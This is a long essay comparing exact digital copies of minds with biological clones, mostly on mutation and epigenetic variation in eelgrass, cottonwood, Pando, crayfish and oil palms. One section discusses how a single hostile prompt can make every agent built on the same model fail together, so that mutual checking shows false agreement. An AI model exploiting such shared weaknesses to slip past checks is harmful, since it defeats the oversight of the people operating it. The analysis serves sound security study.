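# Exact Digital Copies and the Hidden Variation Within Biological Clones

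## Biological clones, digital copies and the claim that copies are easier to exploit

A biological clone is the whole set of organisms descended from one founder without sex. Its members share the founder's genome and are commonly called identical, though they are not quite. Two copies of a computer file can match in every bit, and if a mind ever ran as software, its copies could too. A disease that can kill one plant of a cloned crop can often kill the whole field. Some writers on computer security and artificial minds expect exact digital copies to be similarly vulnerable, or more so, reasoning that whatever deceives or corrupts one copy should work on all the others.

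### How a clone grows

An aspen seed grows into a tree with a single trunk. The tree's roots spread sideways, and buds along them send up more trunks, some many metres from the first. Each trunk has its own leaves and bark, and can survive if the root joining it to its neighbours rots away. Botanists call each physically separate member of a plant clone, such as an aspen trunk, a ramet. A grove that grew from one seed may contain thousands of ramets. Pando, in Utah, is the best-known example.

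Growers can clone a vine, without a second parent, by cutting a length of stem and rooting it in damp soil. The new plant has the parent's genome, and they can take cuttings from it in turn. Growers propagate grapes, potatoes and Cavendish bananas without seed.

Calling clones "identical" makes most sense as a contrast with sexual reproduction. A seed with two parents gets a newly shuffled half of its genome from each, so siblings differ at many places in their DNA. Growth from a root bud or a cutting needs only ordinary cell division, which copies the whole genome without shuffling it, so a routine genetic test will usually give the same result for every ramet (each plant in the clone). But cells occasionally make errors when they copy DNA, and the chemical marks that turn genes up or down can shift during life without changing the sequence. Chance events during growth also make organisms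 differ, even when their genes and surroundings match.

In *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, the essayist Gwern Branwen complains that science fiction treats human clones like AIs copied inside a computer, when a real human clone would be an identical twin born at another time. He attributes roughly half of the variation in psychological traits to genes and perhaps a fifth to shared upbringing, which leaves about three-tenths to neither. These figures are working assumptions in a piece of speculative world-building, not measurements, but the distinction he draws is sound. A clone starts with the same genome as the original and then develops separately, whereas a digital copy reproduces whatever the original had become by the moment of copying, including its memories.

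### What a copied mind would be

Developers could store a digital mind as a file, called the template, and run it as many times as they like. Each running copy would be an instance, with its own inputs and memory from the moment it starts. The philosophers Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, count the ease and speed of exact reproduction among the most basic features of software. In a footnote, they leave open whether an exact copy would be a new person or the same person occurring again. The answer matters little for exploitation, because a trick works or fails on a running instance whether or not that instance is a new person. Holden Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, imagines simulated people whom anyone with the right computers could copy instantly and accurately. He thinks such people are probably possible someday but not now.

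Two very different things could serve as a template. One is an AI model, a file of numbers that training has adjusted to turn inputs into useful outputs. AI models already exist, and a company that offers a chatbot runs many instances of the same model at once.

The other is an emulated brain, and no human brain has been emulated. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there is none.

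The fruit fly is the nearest thing so far. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body that walks, grooms and feeds. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* puts the brain model at more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, the contacts between neurons. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains which parts of the model came from the animal. Microscopy supplied the wiring and the number of contacts. Software predicted which chemical signal each synapse uses, and the modellers gave every neuron the same firing threshold and time constants because nobody can measure those cell by cell.

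According to Zanichelli and colleagues, work on emulating mouse and human brains is still at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest dense reconstruction of mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre and contains about 120,000 of the animal's roughly 70 million neurons. In 2024, a Chinese group used a supercomputer to simulate 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that the simulation ran 120 times slower than real time, covered about five minutes of biological time, and relied on guesses about which neurons connect. The same essay predicts a human emulation within the next few decades, but the experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought that emulations will not come soon and may never come. They thought any that do come will probably arrive in the distant future or after human-level AI.

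Whether any AI model is a mind is an open question. Researchers do not agree on what consciousness depends on, as *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) points out, so they have no agreed way to tell whether a machine has it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports two surveys. Of the professional philosophers surveyed in 2020, 3.39 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious, and 82.42 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 1 per cent that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, 25 per cent that they would exist by 2034 and 70 per cent that they would exist by 2100. Both surveys concern systems much weaker than those of late 2026. More recently, *AI and Consciousness* (2026) finds that the science leans cautiously towards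 "no", while *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) places current systems in a "contested middle" between the clear case of a human and the clear case of a thermostat.

AI models are thus the only exact copies of anything mind-like that anyone can experiment on, so they stand in for copied minds as evidence. They are a good substitute for studying how attackers get a copy to break its rules, because an attacker can do this to a chatbot whether or not it feels anything. It is harder to use them to study a copy's interests. Shulman and Bostrom hold that a system can have preferences, in the sense of states that explain its goal-directed behaviour, without assuming that it is conscious. But a being with something to lose might guard itself in ways that a chatbot does not, and experiments on chatbots would miss that.

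### The claim and where it comes from

An exploit is an input, argument or offer that makes a system act against its own interests or rules, such as a malformed message sent to a computer or a confidence trick played on a person. *Vulnerable digital minds* (Ziesche, 2025) lists exploits that might threaten a digital mind, including phishing, persuasion that leads it to give up sensitive information, and coercion into work that harms it. The paper also lists stolen computing power and corrupted data, which fall outside this definition because they affect the mind through its hardware or files rather than through anything it reads or hears.

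A monoculture is a population dominated by one type, whether a crop variety or a program. A population is uniformly exploitable when an exploit that works on one member works on all or nearly all of them. The claim tested here has two parts. The first is that one exploit works on every exact copy of a mind. The second is that copies should be more uniformly exploitable than any clonal species, because they lack even the small differences found among members of a clone.

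Identical targets help an attacker mostly because the attacker has to find a working attack only once. Suppose each attack has a 1 per cent chance of working on a given type of target, and the attacker never runs out of new attacks to try. Defeating a thousand unrelated targets takes about 100 attempts for each, or 100,000 in total. If the targets are exact copies, the attacker needs about 100 attempts to defeat the first and can then use the same attack once on each of the other 999, which makes roughly 1,100 attempts.

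An attacker who holds a copy can also search for weaknesses in private. Karnofsky suggests that digital people might discover their own biases by playing the same argument to several copies of themselves in different voices. A swindler could plainly use this method too, and Karnofsky warns that if copies circulated freely, anyone with a server could abuse them.

However, an attack chosen at random fails against all thousand copies 99 times in 100, and the average number of victims is ten per attack in both populations. Copying replaces frequent small losses with rare total ones. It also means that copies of a strong template all resist an attack, just as copies of a weak one all fail.

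The comparison with farming is common in computer security largely because of *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body that had already campaigned against Microsoft's dominance, published the report and said that it and the seven authors had reached their conclusions independently. *CyberInsecurity* cites an estimate that Windows made up 94 per cent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. It describes two ways to prepare for failure. Replication, such as a backup generator, protects against random faults, because two machines seldom break by accident at the same moment. It does little against an attack that can reach every machine with the same flaw. Protecting against such an attack requires variety, and the report compares computer users to farmers who grow more than one crop so that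 a blight cannot destroy everything. According to the report, the worms Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers".

The report argues from principle, using two outbreaks as illustration, and does not compare a uniform network with a mixed one. The machines were also not exact copies. Two Windows computers of 2003 could differ in their settings, updates and added programs, so they were more like a pair of ramets than two copies of a file. The lead author lost his job at the consultancy @Stake after the report appeared. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), he felt vindicated three years later, when Microsoft announced that it would scramble code in Windows Vista to make it more resistant to worms. Microsoft's decision supports the principle but does not show how large the effect is.

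Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* applies the argument to AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks. Organisations often set several agents to check one another, expecting that at least one will catch any mistake. If the agents run on one model, or on models with similar training, they have what the institute calls "shared DNA", and a single hostile prompt can make them all fail at once. The operator then sees unanimous agreement, which looks like success. The institute cites a study of over 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time. If the questions had four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time, so 60 per cent would be well above chance. The study covered ordinary mistakes by different models, not attacks on copies of one model,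 but it shows that related systems share weaknesses, and exact copies are as closely related as systems can be.

Shulman and Bostrom approach copying from ethics, discussing the claim that vast numbers of mass-produced minds might have on the world's resources rather than attacks on those minds. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) make the link to exploitation explicit in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, where they worry that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an "enormous exploited underclass" if there were market demand for such compliance. Nobody has to search for a weakness in this case, because buyers choose the template for its weakness and every copy inherits it, much as growers who multiply a plant for its fruit also multiply its susceptibilities.

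Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) give the most recent statement of the general idea in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that the danger lies in a weakness all members of a population share, however strong each member is. Their measure, SAR, is the smallest number of distinct attacks that compromises a chosen share of a population, divided by the population's size. They cite Geer and colleagues and mention genetic diversity as a defence against viruses. All this work, though, uses biology only as an illustration. Supporting the second part of the claim, that copies are easier to exploit than clones, requires knowing how much the members of real clones differ and whether those differences ever stopped a parasite.

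### Three tests for a protective difference

A difference protects a member of a population only if it exists, lasts in that member, and touches the part that the attacker uses.

Inspection can show whether two copies differ. A laboratory can sequence two ramets and count the places where their DNA differs. A computer can compare two stored copies of a template digit by digit. If they match, any difference between their instances must arise while the instances run, for example from their inputs or from random choices in their output.

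Differences within a population must also last if they are to protect it against repeated attacks. Suppose a trick works one time in ten in each of two populations. In the first, a tenth of the members fall for it every time and the rest never do. In the second, every member has an independent one-in-ten chance of falling for it at each attempt. One round against everybody fools about the same number in both, but after twenty rounds the attacker has fooled only a tenth of the first population and about 88 per cent of the second. A mutation that a ramet carries in all its cells is a lasting difference. When an AI model chooses its words partly at random, the resulting differences between its instances do not last, so they give less protection with each further attempt.

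Differences between copies offer protection only if they affect the part that the attacker uses. The worms of the early 2000s infected Windows computers that held different documents and belonged to different people, because the infection depended on neither. A ramet with unusual leaves is no better protected against a fungus that enters through the roots. An instance that has spent the morning on tax law is no safer from a fraud than one that has spent it on gardening questions, unless the tax work happened to describe that fraud.

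A difference can meet all of these conditions and still do harm. For example, a mutation that breaks a resistance gene exists, lasts, and lies where the fungus attacks, but it leaves the ramet worse off than its neighbours.

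## How mutation makes the members of a clone differ

Every ramet grows from cells that have copied the founder's genome many times, and any round of copying can introduce an error. An error in a leaf cell is lost when the leaf dies. For a whole ramet to differ from its neighbours, the error has to arise in a cell whose descendants build new plants, and those descendants have to replace the cells without it.

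### From one cell to a whole ramet

A shoot grows from its tip, where a small group of stem cells divides for as long as the shoot lives. The new cells form the leaves, the stem and the buds of new shoots. In *A somatic genetic clock for clonal species*, Yu, Renton and colleagues (2024) used a laser microscope to examine the growing tips of eelgrass, a flowering plant that forms meadows on shallow seabeds. They estimated that the outer layer of a tip has seven to twelve stem cells and that three or four of them give rise to each new shoot.

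Suppose a tip has ten stem cells and one of them miscopies a letter of DNA. About a tenth of the cells that the tip produces will then carry the mutation, which makes the ramet a mosaic, a plant whose cells do not all have the same genome. If a side shoot grows from three of the ten stem cells, there is a 70 per cent chance that it lacks the mutation. Otherwise, about a third of the side shoot's own stem cells will carry it. If three out of ten do, the next shoot to branch off has a 29 per cent chance of losing the mutation and a little under 1 per cent chance of starting from mutated cells alone.

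Biologists call this process somatic genetic drift. The mutation need not help or harm the plant, because its share of the stem cells changes by chance, depending on which few cells start each new shoot. After enough branchings, it has either vanished or reached every stem cell in some shoot. Geneticists call the second outcome fixation, and everything that then grows from the shoot, including later ramets, inherits the mutation. A neutral mutation that begins in one of ten stem cells has a one in ten chance of becoming fixed.

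Drift can also happen inside a single tip. When a stem cell divides, one daughter may stay while the other leaves to form tissue, and the mix of stem cells does not change. Sometimes both daughters stay and a neighbouring stem cell leaves instead, which can change the mix. Yu and colleagues calculated that eelgrass mutations that reach fixation take two to six years to do so with branching alone, but three to five weeks if stem cells replace one another inside the tip.

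The number of stem cells does not affect how fast fixed mutations build up in the long run. If a tip has N stem cells and each acquires u new mutations a year, the tip acquires N × u a year. Each of these has a 1-in-N chance of fixation, so u mutations a year become fixed, whatever N is. Simulations by Yu and colleagues matched this result under every branching pattern they tried. After an initial lag, the number of fixed mutations in a ramet rose linearly with the clone's age. The lag is short when a few cells found each shoot, but it would be extremely long in animals or algae that multiply by splitting in two, because half the body founds each new individual.

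A mutation can take over one layer of a growing tip without spreading to the others. An eelgrass tip has an outer layer one cell thick over an inner mass, and many other plants have three layers. Cells in the outer layer normally divide sideways, so their daughters stay in that layer. A mutation that arises there can therefore spread throughout a ramet's skin without reaching the tissue beneath. Eelgrass leaves come mostly or entirely from the outer layer, so a leaf sample can look uniformly mutated even when the rest of the plant lacks the mutation. Yu and colleagues could not rule out occasional divisions that cross between layers, which would spread a mutation to the whole plant.

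### Counting mutations in eelgrass and cottonwood

The best evidence that whole ramets come to differ is from an eelgrass meadow in the Archipelago Sea, off southern Finland. In *Multi-level genetic variation and somatic genetic drift in the model seagrass species*, Yu (2022) reports that divers collected 24 ramets along a line running out from the shore. Genome sequencing confirmed that all 24 came from one seed, but they differed at 7,054 places where each ramet had a fixed genotype, meaning the same DNA letters in essentially all its sampled cells.

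Fixed differences are easier to detect than mosaic ones. Sequencing machines make mistakes, so laboratories read each stretch of DNA many times, here an average of 81. Eelgrass has two copies of its genome, and a fixed new mutation changes one of them, so it appears in about 40 of the 81 reads. A mutation present in a tenth of the cells appears in only about four, which is hard to tell from error. Yu therefore had the DNA of three ramets read about 1,370 times each, enough for such a mutation to appear in around 70 reads, and found very large numbers of mosaic mutations. The published version of the study, *Somatic genetic drift and multilevel selection in a clonal seagrass* (2020), adds that natural selection removed harmful mutations more strongly within ramets than among them. Neighbouring cells in the tip probably outcompete a stem cell crippled by a mutation before its descendants can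 take over a shoot.

Yu and colleagues later used the steady accumulation of fixed mutations to estimate the ages of clones. They calibrated the method with three eelgrass clones that had grown for 4 years and two that had grown for 17, and found that a ramet gains about half a fixed mutation a year. They then dated 15 wild clones from around the world. Most were younger than 40 years, but four were older than 270, and the oldest, in Finland, was dated to 1,403 years, with about 700 fixed mutations in its average ramet. Size was a poor guide to age, since one Estonian clone whose sampled ramets lay within about 20 metres was 352 years old. The oldest date depends on the rate measured over 17 years having held for more than eighty times as long. The model gives good reason to expect that, but no clone of known age is nearly old enough to test it.

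Hofmeister, Denkena and colleagues (2020), in *A genome assembly and the somatic genetic and epigenetic mutation rate*, studied a black cottonwood, a poplar like the aspen, near Mount Hood in Oregon. The tree fell more than 300 years ago, and two new trunks sprouted from its stump, the second 80 to 100 years after the first. The researchers dated eight branches by counting growth rings, sequenced leaves from each, and found 91 high-confidence mutations among the branches of one trunk and 95 among those of the other. From the pattern of branching they estimated a rate of 1.33 × 10⁻¹⁰ mutations per base, per copy of the genome, per year. With two copies of a genome of about 392 million bases, that comes to about one new mutation every ten years in each line of stem cells. The chemical marks on the tree's DNA changed thousands of times more often per site than the DNA sequence did.

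The cottonwood estimate is quite uncertain. It comes from one root system, and its 95 per cent confidence interval spans a 27-fold range, from 1.53 × 10⁻¹¹ to 4.18 × 10⁻¹⁰. Some other long-lived trees give similar figures. Hanlon, Otto and Aitken (2019), in *Somatic mutations substantially increase the per‐generation mutation rate in the conifer*, compared the tops and bottoms of 20 Sitka spruces averaging 76 metres in height and found 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ mutations per base per generation. The cottonwood rate gives 2.66 × 10⁻⁸ when multiplied by an assumed maximum lifespan of 200 years. Orr, Padovan and colleagues (2020), in *A phylogenomic approach reveals a low somatic mutation rate*, reported that a large eucalyptus had a rate per generation only about ten times that of thale cress, a small weed a hundredth its size. The eelgrass rate is much higher, at 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ fixed mutations per site per year,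 which is at least 17 times the cottonwood rate even after allowing for eelgrass's two genome copies, so a rate measured in one species can be badly wrong for another.

### What the mutations in Pando can and cannot show

Pando, an aspen clone, covers 42.6 hectares and has about 47,000 stems. Pineau and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic of somatic mutations in one of Earth’s largest organisms, Pando*, sequenced leaves from 184 trees spaced 50 metres apart across Pando and the aspens around it. Of these trees, 89 belonged to Pando. To cover so many, they sequenced only scattered fragments of each genome, reading each one about 13 times on average.

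They then had to work out which variants had arisen since the founding seed. They discarded any that also occurred in neighbouring clones or in a set of 100 aspens from the surrounding region. They also discarded variants found in more than 80 per cent of Pando's trees, which were probably inherited from the seed, and variants found in only one tree, which might have been reading errors. This left 3,942 putative somatic mutations. The last rule also removed every genuine mutation that only one sampled tree carried, including those that distinguish a single ramet from all the others.

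To estimate Pando's age, the team built a family tree of the samples from their mutations and used the cottonwood rate to convert its depth into years. They also sequenced 12 samples eight times each to test how reliably they could detect mutations. Mutations they identified with the help of the repeats had turned up only about a fifth of the time in the original single pass. They took this to mean either that they were missing about four-fifths of the real mutations, which would make the clone about 37,000 years old, or that only a fifth of those they had detected were real, which would make it as young as 12,000. An earlier version of the preprint gave a wider range of 16,000 to 80,000 years, according to Live Science's *Pando, the world's largest organism, may have been growing nonstop*.

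In a clone that spreads by its roots, stems that stand close together should share more mutations than stems far apart. In Pando this tendency was barely visible, with a correlation of −0.02 between distance and the share of mutations in common (−1 would mean a perfect decline and 0 no relation). Trees sharing a given mutation stood 264 metres apart on average, compared with 280 metres if mutations were scattered at random. The correlation was stronger, at −0.44, among leaves collected only metres apart. Pineau and colleagues suggest that roots growing up to 15 metres in each generation of stems may have mixed the clone thoroughly over thousands of years. Alternatively, many of the mutations may be local to the leaves and never reach the cells that make new stems.

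The journal eLife published two anonymous reviews alongside *Mosaic of somatic mutations in one of Earth's largest organisms, Pando*, both critical of the data. Pando has three copies of each chromosome, so a new mutation present in every cell should appear in a third of the reads. The researchers accepted sites with as few as four reads, where such a mutation has a 20 per cent chance of not appearing. A mutation confined to a layer that supplies a third of the leaf's cells should appear in only a ninth of the reads, so even at the average depth of 13 reads the chance of missing it is about 20 per cent. One reviewer pointed out that accepting mutations found in two of eight repeats could equally well let in recurring errors. The same reviewer doubted the reported significance of the −0.02 correlation, which seemed to fall well inside the range that random shuffling produced.

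The other reviewer concluded that no reanalysis could fix the age estimate, because the data were unsuitable for finding somatic mutations reliably. This reviewer also objected to the cottonwood rate and suggested measuring a rate for aspen itself by counting the rings of its branches. Pineau and colleagues get an age of about 34,000 years if all the mutations they detected are real and they missed none. The highest rate in the cottonwood confidence interval would reduce that to 11,000 years, and the lowest would raise it to nearly 300,000. Their published range of 12,000 to 37,000 years does not include this uncertainty.

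The second reviewer also read the family tree as a sign of error. It is shaped like a star: nearly all the stems branch from close to the centre and share little later history. Random errors would produce the same shape. But *Aging in a Long-Lived Clonal Tree* (Ally, Ritland and Otto, 2010) reports a star-like pattern in aspen clones in British Columbia. That study used only 14 stretches of DNA, but it counted a mutation only after two further tests had confirmed it. So the star shape is weak evidence against Pineau's mutations. The clustering among nearby leaves is better evidence that at least some of the mutations are real, since random errors should not depend on where a stem stands.

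eLife's editors called the study "useful" and the evidence for several of its main conclusions "incomplete". The paper still carries the label "Not revised", and in August 2026 Friends of Pando's *Pando By the Numbers* still listed it as a reviewed preprint. Friends of Pando, a group that helps to care for the grove, gives an age of at least 9,000 years and considers 9,000 to 16,000 years most likely, since charcoal shows that aspens have grown there continuously for that minimum period and glaciers were on the plateau about 21,000 years ago. Pineau and colleagues reply to the point about glaciers that models place the ice at least 250 metres higher up the plateau than Pando. The charcoal has a weakness of its own, which is that it shows aspens grew on the site but not that they belonged to this clone.

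### How different two of Pando's stems should be

The rate also gives an estimate of how many mutations one line of stem cells has accumulated. If the aspen genome has about 480 million bases, multiplying that by the rate of 1.33 × 10⁻¹⁰ and by the three copies gives 0.19 mutations a year, or about one every five years. That is roughly 2,300 mutations over 12,000 years and 7,100 over 37,000. Using the length of the assembled cottonwood genome instead would lower both figures by 18 per cent. Two ramets whose lineages split when the clone was young would each have accumulated their own mutations, so they would differ at about 4,600 to 14,200 places. Ramets that share a more recent ancestor would differ at fewer.

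These figures depend less on the cottonwood rate than they appear to. Pineau and colleagues divided their mutation count by that rate to get their ages, so multiplying the ages by the same rate returns the count, scaled up to the whole genome. If aspens mutate three times as fast, Pando is a third as old and its stems differ just as much. Errors in detecting mutations, however, affect the figures in full. An estimate that avoids them has to start from an age obtained another way. The 9,000 to 16,000 years favoured by Friends of Pando give about 1,700 to 3,100 mutations per lineage, or 200 to 9,600 across the rate's confidence interval.

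By a rough estimate, two of Pando's most distantly related ramets differ at only 1 to 3 per cent as many places as two sibling seedlings. Hofmeister and colleagues note that the two copies of the genome in a cottonwood match at 99.9 per cent of sites, so about one letter in a thousand differs. If aspens are similar, a parent's two copies differ at around 480,000 places. Two seedlings of the same parents receive different letters from the mother at about half of the places where her two copies differ, and likewise from the father, which makes a little under 480,000 differences in all.

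Few of the differences between such ramets will fall in the genes that a parasite encounters. If mutations fall evenly across the genome, two such ramets have a 3 to 9 per cent chance of differing at all in a given gene 3,000 letters long, whereas two seedlings would differ at about three of those letters. The true chance for the ramets is probably lower, because the cottonwood's mutations were scarcer in genes than elsewhere. At 0.19 mutations per stem per year, however, Pando's 47,000 stems together gain about 9,000 mutations a year, so a change that is very unlikely to separate two particular ramets may well exist somewhere in the grove.

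When a mutation does alter a plant, the change can be striking. Hofmeister and colleagues cite the nectarine, which arose as a somatic mutation in peach. In wild clones, damage may be more common. Ally and colleagues estimated the ages of 20 male aspen clones from their mutations and counted the viable pollen each produced. Older clones produced less. The average loss across the sample was 8 per cent, and the oldest clone had kept less than a quarter of its fertility. This is probably because a clone with defective pollen can keep spreading by its roots, so nothing removes mutations that harm only the pollen. The study found a correlation but did not trace the loss to particular mutations, and Ally and colleagues acknowledge that inherited chemical marks might be responsible instead.

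### How little a clone can vary

Members of a very young clone can be nearly identical. The marbled crayfish is an all-female species whose eggs develop without fertilisation. According to *Phylogeographic reconstruction of the marbled crayfish origin*, the animals first reached Germany in 1995 as aquarium pets and are now largely a single clone worldwide. Each crayfish grows from one egg, rather than from a growing tip or a shoot founded by several cells, so every mutation in the egg is present throughout the daughter's body and becomes fixed in a single generation.

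The first comparison of whole marbled crayfish genomes, in 2018, covered eleven animals from aquariums, German lakes and Madagascar. The team found only 416 single-letter variants among them, and no animal had more than four that changed a protein. However, the team appears to have searched only the part of the genome it could compare reliably, about a fifth of the total. In *Genome analysis of the monoclonal marbled crayfish reveals genetic separation*, Maiakovska, Andriantsoa and colleagues (2021) used an improved method to compare ten wild animals from eight European countries with a descendant of the 1995 aquarium stock. Each wild animal differed from that descendant at between 5,722 and 6,007 places. The crayfish genome is about 3.5 billion letters long, so they differed at roughly one letter in 600,000. On the estimate above, Pando's most distant ramets differ at between one letter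 in 34,000 and one in 104,000.

The wild crayfish differ from one another even less than these totals suggest, because they share many of the variants that separate them from the aquarium stock. European and Malagasy animals already form two distinguishable groups, but only 4 per cent of all the variants the team found lie in the protein-coding parts of genes. The crayfish have thrived despite being so similar. In Madagascar the area they occupy grew about a hundredfold between 2007 and 2017, to more than 100,000 square kilometres, and Maiakovska and colleagues estimated that one nine-hectare German lake held about 192,000 of them.

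Eelgrass can come even closer to exact copying for a few years. Yu and colleagues sequenced shoots from their three four-year-old clones, reading each genome about 900 times, and detected no fixed mutations in the shoots from two of them. The ramets from Finland suggest that many individual cells in those shoots would still have carried their own mutations, so the shoots were not exact copies of their founders.

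## Epigenetic differences and chance in development

Two ramets with identical DNA can still grow differently. A leaf cell and a root cell have the same genome but keep different genes active, partly through chemical marks on the DNA and on the proteins that package it. If these marks differ between two members of a clone and make their genes behave differently, biologists call this an epigenetic difference. Chance events during growth, known as developmental noise, also make members of a clone differ.

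### How cells copy chemical marks

The best understood mark is methylation, in which an enzyme attaches a methyl group (one carbon atom with three hydrogens) to a cytosine, the letter C in the DNA alphabet. Plants methylate cytosines in three settings, defined by the letters that follow the C: CG, CHG and CHH, where H is any letter except G. In the Oregon cottonwood, Hofmeister and colleagues found that about 37 per cent of the cytosines in CG sites were methylated, 19 per cent in CHG sites and 2 per cent in CHH sites.

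Cells can copy the marks at CG sites because these sites read the same on both strands of the double helix. C pairs with G and the strands run in opposite directions, so a CG on one strand faces a CG on the other. In a fully methylated site, both Cs have the mark. Before a cell divides, it separates the strands and builds a new partner for each from unmarked letters, so each new helix has the mark on only one strand. An enzyme then finds these half-marked sites and adds the missing marks. Another enzyme does much the same at CHG sites. A CHH site has no matching C on the opposite strand to guide the copying, so the cell has to mark it anew after every division.

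Cells make more mistakes copying methylation than copying the DNA sequence. A wrong DNA letter fits badly against its partner, and the copying machinery cuts out most wrong letters as it goes. Repair enzymes correct most of the rest. Cells have no comparable check on methylation. If the enzyme misses a half-marked site, one of the two new helices made at the next division has no mark on either strand and no trace of the original. Cells also sometimes add a mark where there was none.

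Hofmeister and colleagues found that, each year, a line of stem cells in their tree lost the marks at about 5.8 of every million methylated CG sites and gained marks at about 1.8 of every million unmethylated ones. At CHG sites there were 4.1 losses and 0.33 gains per million. These rates are roughly 2,500 to 44,000 times the tree's mutation rate per DNA letter. Even so, most marks last. At these rates, about 0.2 per cent of methylated CG sites would lose their marks over 330 years, the team's estimate of the tree's age. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because the researchers could sample only branches that had survived and could detect only changes present in most cells of a leaf.

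Thale cress also passes changes in methylation to its seedlings, but these could arise either in ordinary growth or in the cells that make eggs and pollen. *AlphaBeta*, the paper describing the method behind the cottonwood estimates, proposes using trees to distinguish these sources, because the branches of one tree grow without sexual reproduction. The longer two of the cottonwood's branches had been growing separately, the more their CG and CHG marks differed. Changes were also most common in the same parts of the genome as in thale cress. Hofmeister and colleagues concluded that most inherited changes begin as copying errors in ordinary cell division. Plant clones should therefore accumulate them too, since ramets arise by ordinary cell division.

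Most of these changes seem to have little effect. Methylation differed among the eight branches in 10,909 regions of DNA, which made up about 1 per cent of the methylated part of the genome. Leaves from different branches also differed in the activity of 2,937 of the tree's 34,700 genes, but these differences did not consistently increase with the time since the branches separated. The team described four genes whose activity varied with nearby methylation, but did not establish that the methylation caused the variation. Gene activity probably depends more on the conditions around each branch than on the marks it inherited.

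### A lost mark in cloned oil palms

In rare cases, losing marks at one place transforms the plant. In the 1980s, growers learned to multiply their best oil palms by tissue culture, raising whole plants in a laboratory from small pieces of tissue. Science News' *Bad Karma can ruin palm oil crops* reports that when the palms matured, some bore shrivelled fruit with very little oil. Growers call this fruit "mantled", after its thick outer coat. The affected palms are somaclonal variants, plants that differ from their parent because of changes that arose in the culture. *Protein Profiling and Histone Deacetylation Activities in Somaclonal Variants of Oil Palm* reports that about 5 per cent of tissue-cultured clones have such changes.

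Researchers suspected an epigenetic cause long before they found it. *Tissue Culture of Oil Palm* explains that some mantled palms recovered partly or completely after a time in the field, which would be unlikely if the fault were a mutation. The trait did not appear among seedlings in the proportions expected of a gene. Tests found no difference in DNA sequence between mantled and normal palms, although the mantled ones had less methylation overall.

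Ong-Abdullah, Ordway and colleagues (2015), in *Loss of Karma transposon methylation underlies the mantled somaclonal variant*, compared methylation across the genomes of genetically identical palms from several clones and traced the mantled abnormality to a transposon called Karma. A transposon is a stretch of DNA that can copy itself into new places, and plants normally keep their transposons heavily methylated and inactive. In every mantled clone, Karma had lost methylation. Karma sits inside DEFICIENS, a gene that helps determine which organs a flower forms. Without its methylation, Karma disrupts the reading of the gene, so the cell makes a shortened version of the gene's message. The male parts of the flower then develop as female ones, and the fruit does not ripen properly. *Unveiling the Secrets of Oil Palm Genetics* adds that the palms also lose certain small RNA molecules during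 tissue culture. In plants, such molecules help direct methylation to transposons.

The damage was serious enough to stop most attempts to clone the best hybrids, according to the summary of the team's data, *Loss of Karma transposon methylation underlies oil palm somaclonal mantling*. One reason is that growers cannot see the fault until the palm flowers, typically two to three years after planting. They also cannot rely on the parent's appearance. Ooi, Choo and colleagues, in *Karma-EgDEF1 methylation in Elaeis guineensis clonal mother palms*, studied cloned palms that looked normal but produced many mantled plants when cloned again. The oil palm shows that an epigenetic difference can last and have a large effect, but in this case the difference harms the palms that have it.

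### What is left when genes and environment match

Coat patterns in guinea pigs gave geneticists an early measure of developmental noise. The American geneticist Sewall Wright published an analysis of white-patched coats in 1920 and later extended it with his student Herman Chase. *Epidemiology, epigenetics and the ‘Gloomy Prospect’* (Davey Smith, 2011) reproduces their figures. In a randomly bred stock, heredity accounted for 40 per cent of the variance in coat pattern, and factors that litter mates did not share accounted for 52 per cent. In an inbred strain whose members were nearly identical genetically, heredity accounted for none of the variance, and unshared factors accounted for 89 per cent.

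These figures suggest that the amount of chance variation was about the same in both groups. Without heredity, 60 per cent of the original variance in the random-bred stock would remain. Chance accounts for 52 of those 60 points, or 87 per cent, close to the 89 per cent found in the inbred strain. Wright and Chase graded the coats independently, and their grades agreed closely enough to show that measurement error contributed little.

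In more than two decades of experiments on laboratory animals, Klaus Gärtner found the same thing for many other traits. Davey Smith reports that inbred rats living in standardised conditions varied almost as much as wild rats. *What makes each of us unique?* (Leao, Duque and Dietrich, 2024) describes a more direct test, in which Gärtner split eight-cell embryos in half to make identical twins and transferred the halves to different foster mothers. Genes and shared environment left 70 to 80 per cent of the variance in body weight unexplained. Gärtner called the source of this remainder the third component.

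If the same were true of a whole population, making its members genetically identical and raising them alike would not make their weights much more uniform. It would remove 20 to 30 per cent of the variance, but the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the variance and would fall by only 11 to 16 per cent.

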